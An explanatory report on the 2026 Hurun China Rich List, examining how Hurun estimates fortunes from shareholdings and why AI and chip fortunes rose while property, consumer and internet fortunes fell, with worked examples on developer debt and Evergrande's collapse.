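# AI and high-tech fortunes rise while property and consumer fortunes fall on the 2026 Hurun China Rich List

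## What Hurun reported in October 2026 and how it estimates a fortune

The Hurun Research Institute in Shanghai has published the Hurun China Rich List, an annual ranking of the richest people in China, since 1999. The 28th list came out on 27 October 2026 with a record 1,529 entries. Each entry is a person, couple or family whose wealth Hurun estimates at 5 billion yuan or more (about 740 million US dollars). Together they hold 32 trillion yuan, 7% more than the year before. Fortunes from artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips and robots grew, while most of those from consumer goods, property and older kinds of manufacturing shrank. Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, called this "a two-speed economy" in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *China's rich list topped by $100 billion TikTok AI fortune* (2026).

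His phrase describes the economy, but he bases it on an estimate of what about 1,500 households own, which is mostly shares. Share prices can move a long way for reasons that have little to do with what a company made or sold that year, so it matters how Hurun values shareholdings.

"Hurun" is Hoogewerf's Chinese name. He studied Chinese and Japanese at Durham University in England, trained as an accountant with Arthur Andersen in London, and has lived in Shanghai since 1997. Hurun is now a research, media and investments group that also ranks companies, start-ups and philanthropists. Its stated purpose is to promote entrepreneurship. Its rankings have had commercial sponsors, including a liquor brand in 2022. The list is a media product, and the people on it do not file returns with Hurun, which has no power to demand them.

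### From a shareholding to a fortune

The arithmetic behind an estimate of this kind is short:

*fortune = (stakes in listed companies × their market capitalisations) + (stakes in unlisted companies × their private valuations) + other assets − known debts*

A listed company's market capitalisation, which is its share price times the number of shares, is public, and its filings name the large shareholders. A founder who owns 25% of a company worth 100 billion yuan therefore has 25 billion yuan, and the compiler mainly has to choose which day's price to use. For a ranking of AI companies in January 2026, Hurun used the closing prices of a single day and made its own estimates for the unlisted companies, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026).

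Unlisted companies are harder to value. Hurun (2022) explained that it compared them with listed companies in the same industry, using the price/earnings ratio, which is market capitalisation divided by yearly profit. Suppose an unlisted parts maker earns 800 million yuan a year and its listed competitors trade at 25 times earnings. The company is then valued at 20 billion yuan, and an owner with 40% has 8 billion. Share prices therefore affect the estimated value of companies that have no shares on any market. If the competitors' shares rise to 50 times earnings, the owner's estimated fortune doubles, even if the parts maker's profit stays the same.

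The ratio cannot be used to value a young company that makes no profit. A compiler usually relies instead on the price investors paid in the latest funding round, and has to judge whether that price is credible. Hurun left the founder of the AI company DeepSeek off the 2025 list because he had said he would not commercialise the business, then included him in 2026 with a fortune of 280 billion yuan.

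The largest fortune on the 2026 list also depends on the valuation of an unlisted company. Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. Yicai's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) reports that Hurun values ByteDance at 3.3 trillion yuan and puts Zhang's stake at more than 20%. His fortune of 670 billion yuan is 20.3% of that valuation, so the stake accounts for practically all of it. If Hurun's valuation of ByteDance is 10% too high, its estimate of Zhang's fortune is too high by 67 billion yuan, more than thirteen times the minimum needed to make the list.

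A founder's fortune can fall even when the company's profit rises. Suppose a kitchen appliance maker earns 10 billion yuan in a year and investors pay 40 times earnings for its shares. Its market capitalisation is 400 billion yuan, and the founder's 25% stake is worth 100 billion. The next year, profit rises 12% to 11.2 billion, but investors now expect slower growth in the future and pay only 25 times earnings. The market capitalisation drops to 280 billion, and the founder's stake loses 30% of its value, falling to 70 billion, even though the founder has sold no shares.

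Something similar happened to Zeng Yuqun, the founder of the battery maker CATL, on the 2022 list. Hurun cut its estimate of his fortune by 28% in a year when CATL's first-half profit rose by more than 80%. The opposite also happens. AMTD Digital, a Hong Kong company with 50 employees and revenues of 20 million dollars, floated in July 2022 at a value of 1.5 billion dollars. Its shares then rose until its market value was just under 500 billion dollars, and for a couple of days its founder was one of the three richest people in China. Two months later the company was worth less than 4 billion dollars.

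In *Hurun rich list mirrors nation's innovative forte* (Shi, 2025), Hoogewerf attributes the rise of technology fortunes partly to investors' higher expectations of those companies' future profits. The list therefore records paper wealth, the current value of shares that the owner has not sold. A market capitalisation applies the latest trading price to every share, including the founder's stake, which would probably sell for less if it were all offered at once.

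### What counts as an entry

Hurun valued the fortunes as of 1 September 2026 and set the cut-off at 5 billion yuan. The list's 1,529 entries are a record only at that cut-off. Earlier lists started at 2 billion yuan and were longer, with 1,893 names in the 2018 ranking, Hurun's *2018 LEXUS* (2018), and 2,918 in 2021, according to Fortune (2021). At 5 billion yuan, the 2021 list would have had 1,465 names, 64 fewer than in 2026, based on a comparison Hurun made a year later. The number of dollar billionaires is just short of a record, at 1,176 in 2026 against 1,185 in 2021, according to Associated Press. The cut-off also stays fixed while prices and the economy grow, so it becomes a little easier to reach each year.

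Hurun ranks couples and families together, and separates out the wealth of wives and daughters only for its list of the richest women. A married couple with 8 billion yuan make one entry, but if they divorced and split it evenly, both would fall below the cutoff. Several shareholders of one company can also have separate entries, as five do for CATL and four for DeepSeek in 2026. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people or businesses are on the list.

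"China" on this list means more than the mainland. 新浪财经's *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (2026), the Sina Finance copy of Hurun's Chinese release, gives the places of residence:

| Where the entry lives | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Mainland China | 1,282 |
| Taiwan | 115 |
| Hong Kong | 102 |
| Abroad | 30 |

Nearly one in six people on the list lives outside the mainland. Fortune notes that Hurun first included Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan in 2021 and that the change accounted for about a third of that year's growth in the list. Counts from before 2021 therefore cover a smaller territory. The 2026 total of 32 trillion yuan includes fortunes from Taiwanese electronics and Hong Kong land, which the mainland's economic statistics don't cover.

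### Main industry and theme

Hurun assigns each entry one main industry, so the industry shares add up to 100%. Industrial products lead in 2026 with 18.5% of entries, according to *胡润百富榜* (2026), a report in the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). Semiconductors have 6.9%. Whatever its main industry, an entry can also fall under a theme, such as AI (10.4% of entries), new energy (6.5%) or robotics (4.9%).

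The two sets of figures overlap, so adding the semiconductor and AI shares to get 17.3% would count some people twice. Hoogewerf names the founder of MetaX, which designs graphics chips, among the year's AI newcomers, and a chip designer also belongs naturally under semiconductors. The published shares are not enough to work out how many people fall into both groups.

Some fortunes also don't fit under a single main industry. Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2025* (2025), in its table of that year's hundred richest, lists the owners of the Hengli group under chemical fibres for textiles. Hoogewerf credits much of their gain in 2026 to shipbuilding, which a reader who saw only the older label would wrongly attribute to fibres.

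### The year of comparison

Nearly every statement about the 2026 list compares it with the 2025 list, which was unusual. The 2025 list had 1,434 entries, 31% more than in 2024, and their combined wealth rose 42% to nearly 30 trillion yuan. Xu (2025) reports in *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming, Sets New Record* that Hoogewerf attributed the increase in entries to a sharp rebound in share prices. The table compares the total wealth of three lists with the main share indices over the same twelve months. The Shenzhen index includes many technology and manufacturing companies, the Shanghai index has more banks and state enterprises, and the Hang Seng covers large companies listed in Hong Kong, including the internet group Tencent.

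| List | Total wealth | Shenzhen Component | Shanghai Composite | Hang Seng |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | −18% | −21% | −12% | −24% |
| 2025 | +42% | +54% | +36% | +42% |
| 2026 | +7% | +8% | +2.7% | −1% |

The total has moved roughly with the markets in each of the three years, as expected from the formula, though three years is a small sample. The headline total therefore mostly reflects share prices, and any further information in the list must come from the differences between fortunes.

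Those differences were hard to see in 2025 because the rally lifted most fortunes. Xu reports that 1,198 rose and 276 fell or stood still. In 2026 the indices barely moved, and more fortunes fell or stood still than rose. The gap between chip and bottled-water fortunes may well have existed in 2025, when the rally raised both.

Hurun has described the falls more mildly than "two-speed economy" suggests. 左 (2026), in *江西6位企业家上榜胡润百富榜 总人数和去年持平*, a report from Jiangxi province, reports that the institute called them a rational pullback after a fast rise and said the fortunes were still well above their level of two years ago. The second-richest man on the list, for example, lost 23% in a year but still has 20% more than in 2024. A pullback explains why fortunes that had shot up in 2025 came down again, so a one-year fall on this list is weak evidence that an industry is in decline. But it doesn't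 explain why many chip fortunes, which had also shot up, went on rising.

### What the estimates miss

Hurun called the valuation of such fortunes "as much an art as it is a science" and admitted to missing people, many of whom go to great lengths to hide their wealth. It said these included shareholders in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, where a 0.3% stake could be enough to make the list. At ByteDance's 2026 valuation, about 0.15% is enough, and an outsider has little chance of finding everyone with such a small stake in a private company. Hurun also named executives, such as Huawei's former chairwoman Sun Yafang, whom it would have expected to include but could not because their shares are held in employee stock schemes.

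In an older BBC interview, reposted by the agency China Speakers Bureau, Hoogewerf compared the list to the tip of an iceberg and conceded that he missed at least half of the truly wealthy because he relied on published assets. The new technology founders are not easy to research either. The Economist's *China’s mysterious new billionaires are conquering the world* (2026) reports that almost nothing was known about DeepSeek's founder when the company alarmed its Western rivals early in 2025.

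The gaps probably differ by industry. A stock market listing or a big funding round puts a price on a company and often names its owners, and many AI, chip and robot companies had one in 2025 or 2026. A family that owns all of a profitable cement works and has never needed outside investors can go unnoticed for decades. Some of the growth in high-tech fortunes is therefore existing wealth becoming visible, and Hurun's figures do not separate it from new wealth.

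Undetected loans make fortunes look too large and their falls too small. Founders often borrow against their shares, using them as security. Suppose a founder holds shares worth 100 billion yuan, has borrowed 30 billion against them and has spent the money. The founder's fortune is 70 billion, but a compiler who does not know of the loan will record 100 billion. If the share price then falls 30%, the compiler records a drop from 100 billion to 70 billion, while the founder's fortune has fallen from 70 billion to 40 billion, a loss of 43%. The losses of heavily indebted owners may therefore be worse than they appear on the list. Frozen shares are hard to value even when a compiler knows about them, because they still have a market price although their owners cannot sell them. Hurun named six entrepreneurs with frozen shares in 2022.

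The choice of snapshot date also affects the estimates. In the two weeks after the 2022 snapshot, the Hang Seng dropped 19%, and the founders of Tencent and NetEase lost a further 30% of their fortunes before Hurun had published the list. In 2026, 证券时报 reports that AI fortunes, including Zhang's, grew again between 1 September and the release. The founder of the robot maker Unitree, which listed in August, was briefly worth more than 130 billion yuan but had 69.5 billion by the snapshot date. Recently listed shares are especially prone to such swings because often only a small part of them is in circulation, so a modest number of trades sets the price for all the rest.

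Hurun tries to reduce these problems through research. Associated Press reports that it cross-checked its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, among others, while acknowledging limitations. The 2022 account also lists bankers, journalists, local governments and Hurun's own databases from earlier years. These checks should catch a wrong shareholding but are less likely to reveal a private loan, and an entrepreneur has reasons to overstate or understate a fortune.

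Some reasons for playing down a fortune are specific to China, where the list's nickname translates as the "fat pig killing list". Three Chinese academics, whose paper comes up in the same BBC interview, found that 17% of entrepreneurs on Hurun's list faced charges, investigation or arrest, against 7% of those not on it. Hoogewerf disputes this and says that no more than 1% of the people on his list have been arrested. The disagreement is partly over what to count, since his figure covers only arrests. The gap between 7% and 17% also doesn't prove that being listed causes legal trouble, because people rich enough for the list would draw attention anyway. Whoever is right, owners who believe that being listed is dangerous have a motive to hold shares through relatives or nominees, which could make Hurun's data less accurate.

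A rival ranking gives a rough idea of the margin of error. New Fortune magazine's 2026 list of 500 entrepreneurs, which counts shareholdings, put the largest fortune in China at 543.9 billion yuan (证券时报, *5439亿元蝉联首富，他刷新中国纪录！2026新财富500创富榜*, 2026). Hurun's largest, a few months later, is 23% higher. Rising AI valuations over the summer may explain part of the gap, but a disagreement of this size is not surprising for a fortune that depends on one unlisted company. Hurun's list is more reliable for the direction of change from year to year and the order of magnitude of a fortune than for exact figures or differences of two or three places in the ranking.

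### Why the dollar figures disagree

English-language news reports convert Zhang's 670 billion yuan into different dollar sums. Yicai gives 100.5 billion dollars and Associated Press a round 100 billion. *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun’s 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 99.7 billion, and *AI fuels Chinese tech executives’ climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026) gives 94 billion. The reports agree on the fortune in yuan, but their conversions imply different exchange rates, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar for the first three and 7.13 for Liu's. Liu's rate matches the one in Hurun's dollar figures for 2025, so it may be out of date.

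The exchange rate also distorts comparisons over time. Hurun valued Zhang's fortune at 65.9 billion dollars in 2025, according to Caproasia's table, and at 100 billion in 2026, a rise of 52%. In yuan, it rose 43%, from 470 to 670 billion. The dollar's fall against the yuan accounts for the difference. It also lowered the threshold for a dollar billionaire from about 7.1 billion yuan to 6.7 billion, which explains some of the 155 dollar billionaires that Associated Press reports China gained in the year. Yuan is the better unit for following mainland fortunes from one list to the next, because Hurun's cut-off and most of the share prices behind those fortunes are in yuan.

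## Property fortunes from 1999 to 2026

In the early years of the Hurun list, property was the largest source of wealth among China's rich. It lost that place for the first time in 2012, according to Reuters (2012), but the biggest developers' fortunes kept growing for several more years.

China's private housing market was new when Hurun published its first ranking in 1999. In 1998, the government had told state employers to stop allotting flats to their staff, and urban families began to buy their own. The state owns all urban land, so developers pay local governments for the right to use a plot for a fixed term, usually 70 years for housing.

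### How developers grew rich

A developer needed little money of its own, because lenders paid for most of the land and buyers paid for most of the building. For example, a developer buys a plot for 100 million yuan, putting in 30 million and borrowing 70 million. Once it has a permit, it sells the flats from drawings, often years before they are ready, for a total of 230 million. The buyers pay in advance, mostly with mortgages. Their money repays the 70 million loan and covers 100 million of building work, leaving the developer with 60 million before interest and tax, twice what it put in.

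Phoenix's *中国富豪榜大洗牌，钱都流向了哪？* (2026) describes the developers' method as borrowing to buy land, then selling fast to grow. Selling flats quickly lets a developer put the buyers' money into another plot sooner. But the developer still owes the buyers their flats, and if it has spent their money on more land and sales then slow down, it can't pay the builders.

The owner's money also funds only a small share of the company as a whole. If a developer has land, unfinished flats and cash worth 1,000 and owes 850 to banks, bondholders, builders and flat buyers, the remaining 150 is the owner's equity.

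| Change in asset values | Assets | Debts | Owner's equity | Change in equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10% | 1,100 | 850 | 250 | +67% |
| none | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | none |
| −10% | 900 | 850 | 50 | −67% |
| −15% | 850 | 850 | 0 | −100% |

Since the debts stay the same, the owner takes the whole gain or loss. The percentage change in equity equals the percentage change in assets multiplied by the ratio of assets to equity, which is 6.7 here. A 10% fall in asset values therefore removes two thirds of the owner's equity of 150.

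Rising prices also let the developer borrow more. If lenders accept debts of 85% of assets, equity of 250 supports assets of 1,667, so after a 10% rise the developer can buy another 567 of land on credit. After a 10% fall, its equity of 50 supports assets of only 333, and it would have to sell 567 of land to return to the same ratio. Many developers buy or sell at about the same time, which pushes land prices further in the same direction.

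### Developers at the top of the list

Yang Huiyan was one of the first to reach the top this way. Her father founded the developer Country Garden and transferred his shares to her, and its stock market listing in 2007 made her the richest person in China. *Turnover at the top* (2026) lists her among the people who have ranked first since 1999.

Wang Jianlin, the chairman of Dalian Wanda, led the list in 2015 with $34.4 billion, ahead of Alibaba's Jack Ma (Chew 2015). Not all of that wealth came from property. Wanda also owned cinemas, and shares in its cinema company had risen more than 550 percent since their debut, according to the property news site Mingtiandi. Ten of the fifty richest people on that list were developers, including Lu Zhiqiang of China Oceanwide, who was eighth.

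Wang kept first place in 2016 with 32.1 billion dollars, according to *Jack Ma Is Still Not China's Richest Man* (Toh, 2016). The fastest riser that year was Yao Zhenhua of the Baoneng group, who was trying to take over Vanke, then the country's largest developer, against its management's wishes. His fortune grew 820% to 17.2 billion dollars. Hoogewerf considered him a new kind of rich person, who made money in financial markets instead of trade or manufacturing. Vanke's chairman questioned the source of Baoneng's funds.

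Hui Ka Yan (Xu Jiayin in Mandarin) founded the developer Evergrande. Mingtiandi reported that he ranked thirteenth in 2015, with 9.4 billion dollars, or about 60 billion yuan. Two years later he was first with 290 billion yuan, which would rank seventh in 2026. His fortune had grown nearly fivefold, faster than the price of flats. A fortune can grow that fast only when the company has little equity relative to its debt or investors expect much more growth, and both were true of Evergrande.

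In 2017 and 2018, mainland developers held about thirty of the top hundred places, their highest share ever, according to Huxiu's *中国亿万富豪，有点不一样了……* (2026). By 2025 only one was left, Wu Yajun of Longfor.

Hurun has included Hong Kong and Taiwan since 2021, which explains a little of that drop. Their residents make up 14% of the full list in 2026. If they make up a similar share of the top hundred, and were no more likely to displace a developer than anyone else on it, they pushed out about four of the thirty developers.

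### The borrowing limits of 2020 and the defaults

In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry met a group of large developers and set out three limits on their debts, which became known as the "three red lines". The table applies them to the developer with assets of 1,000. Suppose its debts of 850 consist of 400 in loans and bonds, 250 in advance payments from buyers and 200 in unpaid bills. It has 100 in cash and must repay 150 of its loans within a year.

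| Limit | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debts at most 70% of assets, both without buyers' advances | (850 − 250) ÷ (1,000 − 250) | 80% |
| Loans and bonds, minus cash, at most 100% of equity | (400 − 100) ÷ 150 | 200% |
| Cash at least 100% of loans due within a year | 100 ÷ 150 | 67% |

This developer breaks all three limits, so the rules barred it from increasing its borrowing. A developer that met all three could increase its borrowing by up to 15% a year.

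Developers barred from additional borrowing kept their existing loans, but they needed ever more money because they were finishing old flats with the proceeds of new ones and paying interest on land they had not yet built on. They could raise cash by selling flats and land cheaply, but many tried this at once, and the lower prices reduced the value of their remaining property.

Evergrande missed interest payments on its dollar bonds in September 2021, and the rating agency Fitch declared it in default that December. Sunac, another of the largest private developers, defaulted in 2022, and Country Garden followed in 2023. Building stopped at many sites, and in the summer of 2022 groups of buyers in dozens of cities refused to keep paying mortgages on unfinished flats. Other families grew wary of paying in advance, so developers lost much of their main source of money besides borrowing.

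Barrett (2021) reports in *New list of richest people in China* that the rich list published in October 2021 was the first without a property tycoon in the top ten. A year later, the list's total wealth had its steepest fall in 24 years. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) names the property crisis, zero-Covid restrictions and a two-year crackdown on technology companies as causes.

It is harder to tell how much of the collapse the limits themselves caused. Huxiu attributes the shift of fortunes from property to technology mostly to policy. It draws on the economist William Baumol, who proposed in 1990 that every society has roughly the same supply of ambitious people and that its rules determine which activities reward them most. On this view, the three red lines made property less rewarding, so talented people went elsewhere.

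The timing fits the first half of this argument better than the second. The limits clearly cut off developers' credit, but the founder of the robot maker Unitree was already building robots in 2018, by Huxiu's own account, and the memory-chip company CXMT dates from 2016. These founders chose their industries while property was still booming. Policy may have steered investors' money towards them later, but that is a narrower claim than Baumol's.

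The underlying weakness was the developers' debt, not the limits. A company with debts equal to 85% of its assets has no equity left after prices fall 15%, whatever the regulator does. Without the limits, the developers would probably have kept borrowing and failed later, with larger debts.

### Evergrande and the estimate of Hui's fortune

Hui fell from fifth place in 2020 to 70th in 2021. Evergrande reported that it owed 2.44 trillion yuan and had assets of 1.84 trillion at the end of 2022. The authorities detained Hui in September 2023 on suspicion of crimes. A Hong Kong court ordered Evergrande's liquidation in January 2024, and the stock exchange delisted its shares in August 2025.

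Two months after that, Hurun's 2025 list still included Hui, in 718th place with 10 billion yuan. That was twice the minimum.

On 20 August 2026 a court in Shenzhen sentenced Hui to life imprisonment and ordered all his personal property confiscated. CCTV's *重磅！许家印被判无期* (2026) reports that the first-instance verdict covered fraudulent fundraising, fraudulent issue of securities and bribery, among other offences. The court fined Evergrande's parent group 8.82 billion yuan and its main property company 7 billion. Courts in Shenzhen sentenced 56 other people the same day. Hurun valued fortunes for the 2026 list twelve days later, and Hui is no longer on it.

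Phoenix describes Hui's 10 billion yuan in 2025 as "shadow wealth" and a conservative book estimate of his nominal holdings. Even that estimate is hard to defend if it rests on Evergrande shares. A liquidator pays creditors before shareholders, and at the end of 2022 Evergrande already owed 600 billion yuan more than its assets were worth. Hui's stake was worth nothing unless the assets recovered by that amount. He may have had other property, including dividends from Evergrande. But the court found that he had taken company property under the guise of dividends, and it ordered the recovery of illegal gains, so much of what he appeared to own probably belonged to other people.

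The error in 2025 was small, about 0.03% of the list's total wealth. The earlier estimates are more doubtful. According to CCTV, the court found that Evergrande and Hui had committed large-scale accounting fraud between 2016 and 2021, inflating assets and hiding debts. Hui topped the list in one of those years.

One method used advance sales. A buyer's advance payment is a debt until the developer hands over the flat, when it becomes revenue. China's securities regulator found in 2024 that Evergrande's main property company had booked 214 billion yuan of revenue too early in 2019 and 350 billion in 2020, which let it report profits it had not yet earned.

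With so little equity, even small misstatements in the accounts matter. Suppose the developer in the example reports assets of 1,000 and debts of 850, but has overstated its assets by 100 and left out debts of 50. Its assets and debts are both really 900, so the owner's reported 150 does not exist. Investors who trust the accounts will still pay for the shares, so the founder will still look rich. Nobody can say how much of the 290 billion yuan of 2017 resulted from false accounts, since the regulator's figures cover later years and investors had other reasons to buy.

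The 2025 list still included Hui, the founder of a bankrupt developer, but not yet the founder of DeepSeek. Some of the apparent shift from property to AI between the 2025 and 2026 lists therefore reflects earlier changes that Hurun recorded late. The effect on the property figures is tiny, unless the 2025 list also included other owners of insolvent developers.

### Property on the 2026 list

Property had 6.4% of entries in 2025, Huxiu reports, which is about 92 of the 1,434. It was the fourth-largest industry, after industrial products, consumer goods and health. Its shares of entries and wealth both fell in 2026, according to Wu Xiaobo Channel's *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”* (2026), which gives no percentages for property. Semiconductors, with 6.9% of entries, have overtaken property.

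A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer property entries, because the whole list grew. Ninety-two entries would be 6.0% of the 2026 list, so a share of 6.2%, for example, would mean the number had risen slightly. A rise is unlikely, however, because property and consumer goods accounted for the highest shares of the 167 people who fell off the list, Wu Xiaobo Channel reports, citing Hoogewerf. Consumer goods had more entries to lose, so property owners must have dropped out at an unusually high rate for their sector to rank beside it.

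Debt helps to explain that rate. An owner with 7 billion yuan leaves the list when the fortune falls by more than 29%. The company's assets must lose about 29% of their value for that to happen if it has no debts, but only slightly more than 4% at the example's ratio of debts to assets. Hoogewerf attributes the dropouts mainly to lower share prices, and debt magnifies changes in share prices in the same way.

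Several of the best-known property tycoons are missing from the 2026 list, including Lu Zhiqiang and Yao Zhenhua, who were both in the top ten a decade ago. Wu Yajun lasted longer than most. Her company, Longfor, was within all three borrowing limits soon after the government introduced them, and it had built up a business in shopping centres, which bring in rent even when flats don't sell.

The developers' companies have also lost ground to state-owned competitors. Of the 100 largest developers by sales in 2021, 47 had dropped out of the top 100 by 2025, according to a ranking by the China Index Academy, a property research firm, reported in Caixin's *China’s Property Slump Knocks Half of Top Developers off Key Ranking* (2026). China Economic Review's *Half of China’s property developers drop from top 100 list* reports that most of the 47 were private and that state-owned companies took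 most of their places.

When a private developer sells flats, the profit raises its founder's fortune, but a state-owned developer's profit goes mainly to the state and moves nobody up Hurun's ranking. The shift from private to state-owned developers would therefore have cut the number of property entries even if China had kept building and selling as many flats as before. The market also shrank. In 2021, 41 developers each sold more than 100 billion yuan of property, and China Economic Review describes a plunge in their number since then. The decline in property fortunes reflects both changes, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

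### Li Ka-shing

One property fortune is still in the top ten in 2026, that of Li Ka-shing of Hong Kong, who is ninth with 253 billion yuan. At 98, he is the oldest self-made person on the list. He was also ninth in 2025, when City News Service described him as a property tycoon and noted that he shares the fortune with his son Victor.

The description fits how he became rich better than what he owns now. The family has large stakes in two listed groups. CK Hutchison has drugstores, telephone networks and utilities, and earns most of its revenue outside China. CK Asset owns and develops property in Hong Kong, on the mainland and in Britain, and also owns British pubs and shares in infrastructure companies. Hurun doesn't break down the fortune, but mainland property is probably a small part of the 253 billion, because it is only one of several businesses in one of the two groups.

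CK Asset also borrows far less than the mainland developers did. With debts of 200 and assets of 1,000, it would lose 100 of its 800 in equity, or 12.5%, if asset values fell 10%. The developer with debts of 850 would lose 67%. Li could therefore have owned a lot of mainland property and still kept most of his fortune through the slump.

His place in the top ten is weak evidence that mainland property still makes people rich. Hurun also counts residents of Hong Kong, where several old families made their money from land. Some of the roughly 92 property entries in 2025 must belong to them, so mainland developers' share of the list was lower than the property industry's overall 6.4%.

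## Consumer and internet fortunes from 2020 to 2026

Zhong Shanshan, the founder of the bottled-water seller Nongfu Spring, led the list in 2021, the first year without a developer in the top ten. He came first again in 2022, 2023 and 2025, according to 东方财富网's *财富一年缩水1200亿！钟睒睒从首富滑落至第二* (2026). Shi notes that Jack Ma of the e-commerce group Alibaba is the only other person to have led four times.

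Zhong lost 120 billion yuan in 2026, and nearly all the other big consumer and internet fortunes shrank. Some of these companies were selling or earning less, while others lost value on the stock market despite reporting higher profits.

### How consumer founders reached the top

Zhong had sold water since the 1990s, but his fortune jumped when Nongfu Spring listed in Hong Kong in September 2020. The company raised $1 billion, Fortune reports, and a year later Hurun estimated Zhong's wealth at $60.5 billion. He still owns about 84% of the company, a stake few founders of listed companies keep, so his fortune follows the share price unusually closely. His other big company, Wantai, makes vaccines and medical tests and also listed in 2020.

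Losses among internet founders helped Zhong stay first on the 2022 list. His fortune grew 17% that year, while Zhang Yiming's fell 28%. Pony Ma, the founder of the games and messaging company Tencent, lost $14.6 billion after a government crackdown on gaming, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

He dropped to second in 2024 with $47.9 billion, $1.4 billion behind Zhang (ABC News, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming tops China's rich list*, 2024). A year later he returned to first place with 530 billion yuan, then a record. Tan (2025) attributes this to a recovery in Hong Kong shares and fast growth at Nongfu Spring.

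Two other consumer fortunes grew even faster in 2025. The fortune of Wang Ning's family rose sixfold to 182 billion yuan after Labubu dolls, sold by his collectible toy company Pop Mart, became a worldwide craze. Lei Jun's company Xiaomi makes phones, household electronics and, since 2024, electric cars. He gained 196 billion yuan, more than anyone else on the list, and Yicai Global (2025) put the rise at 151%.

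### The falls of 2026

In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China's rich list* (2026), Hoogewerf said that Lei was also the "biggest faller" of 2026 and that consumer fortunes had fallen across the board. The table lists seven of the losses in billions of yuan.

| Owner | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Change in % | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
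| Lei Jun | Xiaomi | 326 | 169 | −157 | −48% | Share price, probably also dearer memory chips |
| Zhong Shanshan | Nongfu Spring | 530 | 410 | −120 | −23% | Share price |
| Pony Ma | Tencent | 465 | 346 | −119 | −26% | Share price |
| Colin Huang | PDD | 314 | 202 | −112 | −36% | Probably competition |
| Wang Ning's family | Pop Mart | 182 | 87.5 | −94.5 | −52% | Fading fashion |
| Lin Muqin and his son | Eastroc | 91 | 48 | −43 | −47% | Share price, slower growth |
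| Qin Yinglin and Qian Ying | Muyuan | 187.5 | 155 | −32.5 | −17% | Low pork prices |

Share prices affect all seven fortunes, so the last column lists "share price" only where investors paid less for a business that was still doing well.

The dollar's fall against the yuan made several of the losses look bigger. PDD trades in US dollars, and Xiaomi, Nongfu Spring, Tencent and Pop Mart trade in Hong Kong dollars, which are pegged to the US dollar. An owner of such shares lost about 6% in yuan between the two snapshot dates even if the share price didn't move.

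Wu Xiaobo Channel blames persistently low pork prices for the loss suffered by the founders of Muyuan, a pig farming company. A small change in the price of pork has a large effect on profit. If raising a kilo of pig costs 12 yuan and the selling price drops from 14 yuan to 13, revenue falls 7% but profit halves. Wang Junlin of the liquor maker Langjiu saw his fortune fall 18.4% to 48.5 billion yuan because of a deep slump in the market for baijiu, a Chinese grain spirit, according to Luan (2026), in *胡润百富榜食品饮料富豪身价集体缩水 都是股价惹的祸*.

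The energy drink maker Eastroc increased its revenue by 15.9% and its profit by 20.7% in the first half of 2026, but its mainland shares lost nearly half their value between January and late October. Luan notes that growth was slower than in earlier years, which may have disappointed investors.

证券时报 attributes Pony Ma's loss to lower valuations in Hong Kong and describes Tencent's games, advertising and financial services as steady. But the Hang Seng index fell only 1%, so investors must have marked down Tencent in particular. They did so after 15 January 2026, the date on which the Hurun Research Institute valued fortunes for its global rich list. Ma still had 67.4 billion dollars on that date, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026* (2026). That was about 465 billion yuan, the same as in September 2025.

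Other internet founders lost less. William Ding of the games company NetEase lost 14% of his fortune and Jack Ma lost 12%, according to 东方财富网's *超6000亿！胡润百富榜出炉 张一鸣断层领先* (2026).

The causes are less clear for the other two. PDD owns the discount marketplaces Pinduoduo and Temu, and Chinese online retailers have been spending heavily on discounts and fast delivery to take customers from one another. Phoenix reports that the founders of two rivals, Meituan and JD.com, dropped out of the top 100 in 2026, which suggests that the competition has hurt more than one company. Phoenix attributes Lei's loss to share prices and finds no slump in the latest accounts of Xiaomi, Nongfu Spring or Tencent, though it gives figures only for Nongfu. Xiaomi's costs probably rose as well, since every phone needs memory chips, which became much more expensive in the summer of 2026, according to Hoogewerf's statement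 in 新浪财经.

### Which company cost Zhong 120 billion yuan

Hurun's release attributes the decline in Zhong's fortune to a fall in Wantai's shares, and Yicai and 证券时报 repeat this explanation. Phoenix calculates that he lost more than 60 billion yuan on Nongfu Spring and about 15 billion on Wantai. That leaves up to 45 billion yuan of the decline unexplained, so neither account is complete.

Zhong holds 83.97% of Nongfu, 17.15% directly and 66.82% through his holding company. Tan reports that Nongfu's market value had reached a record 520 billion yuan when the 2025 list came out. By 1 September 2026 it was about 445 billion Hong Kong dollars, according to Phoenix, or 382 billion yuan at 6.7 yuan and 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar.

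| Billion yuan | 2025 list | 2026 list | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nongfu Spring's market value | 520 | 382 | −138 |
| Zhong's 84% | 437 | 321 | −116 |
| Everything else, including Wantai | 93 | 89 | −4 |
| Zhong's fortune | 530 | 410 | −120 |

On these figures, Nongfu made up 82% of the fortune in 2025 and 78% in 2026, which fits the "about 80%" that Shi and 证券时报 give for the two years. The row for everything else is much less certain because it is the difference between two large estimates. A 3% error in Nongfu's value would change the remainder by more than 10 billion. If Nongfu's share was exactly 80% in both years, it accounts for 96 billion of the loss and everything else for 24 billion, so Nongfu is still the main cause.

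Wantai was too small to have cost Zhong 120 billion yuan. His wealth outside Nongfu was roughly 100 billion in 2025, so even losing all of it would not have cost him that much. He owns 70.92% of Wantai, according to 东方财富网. Wantai's market value fell from 56.8 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 35 billion in early September 2026, which reduced his fortune by about 15.5 billion.

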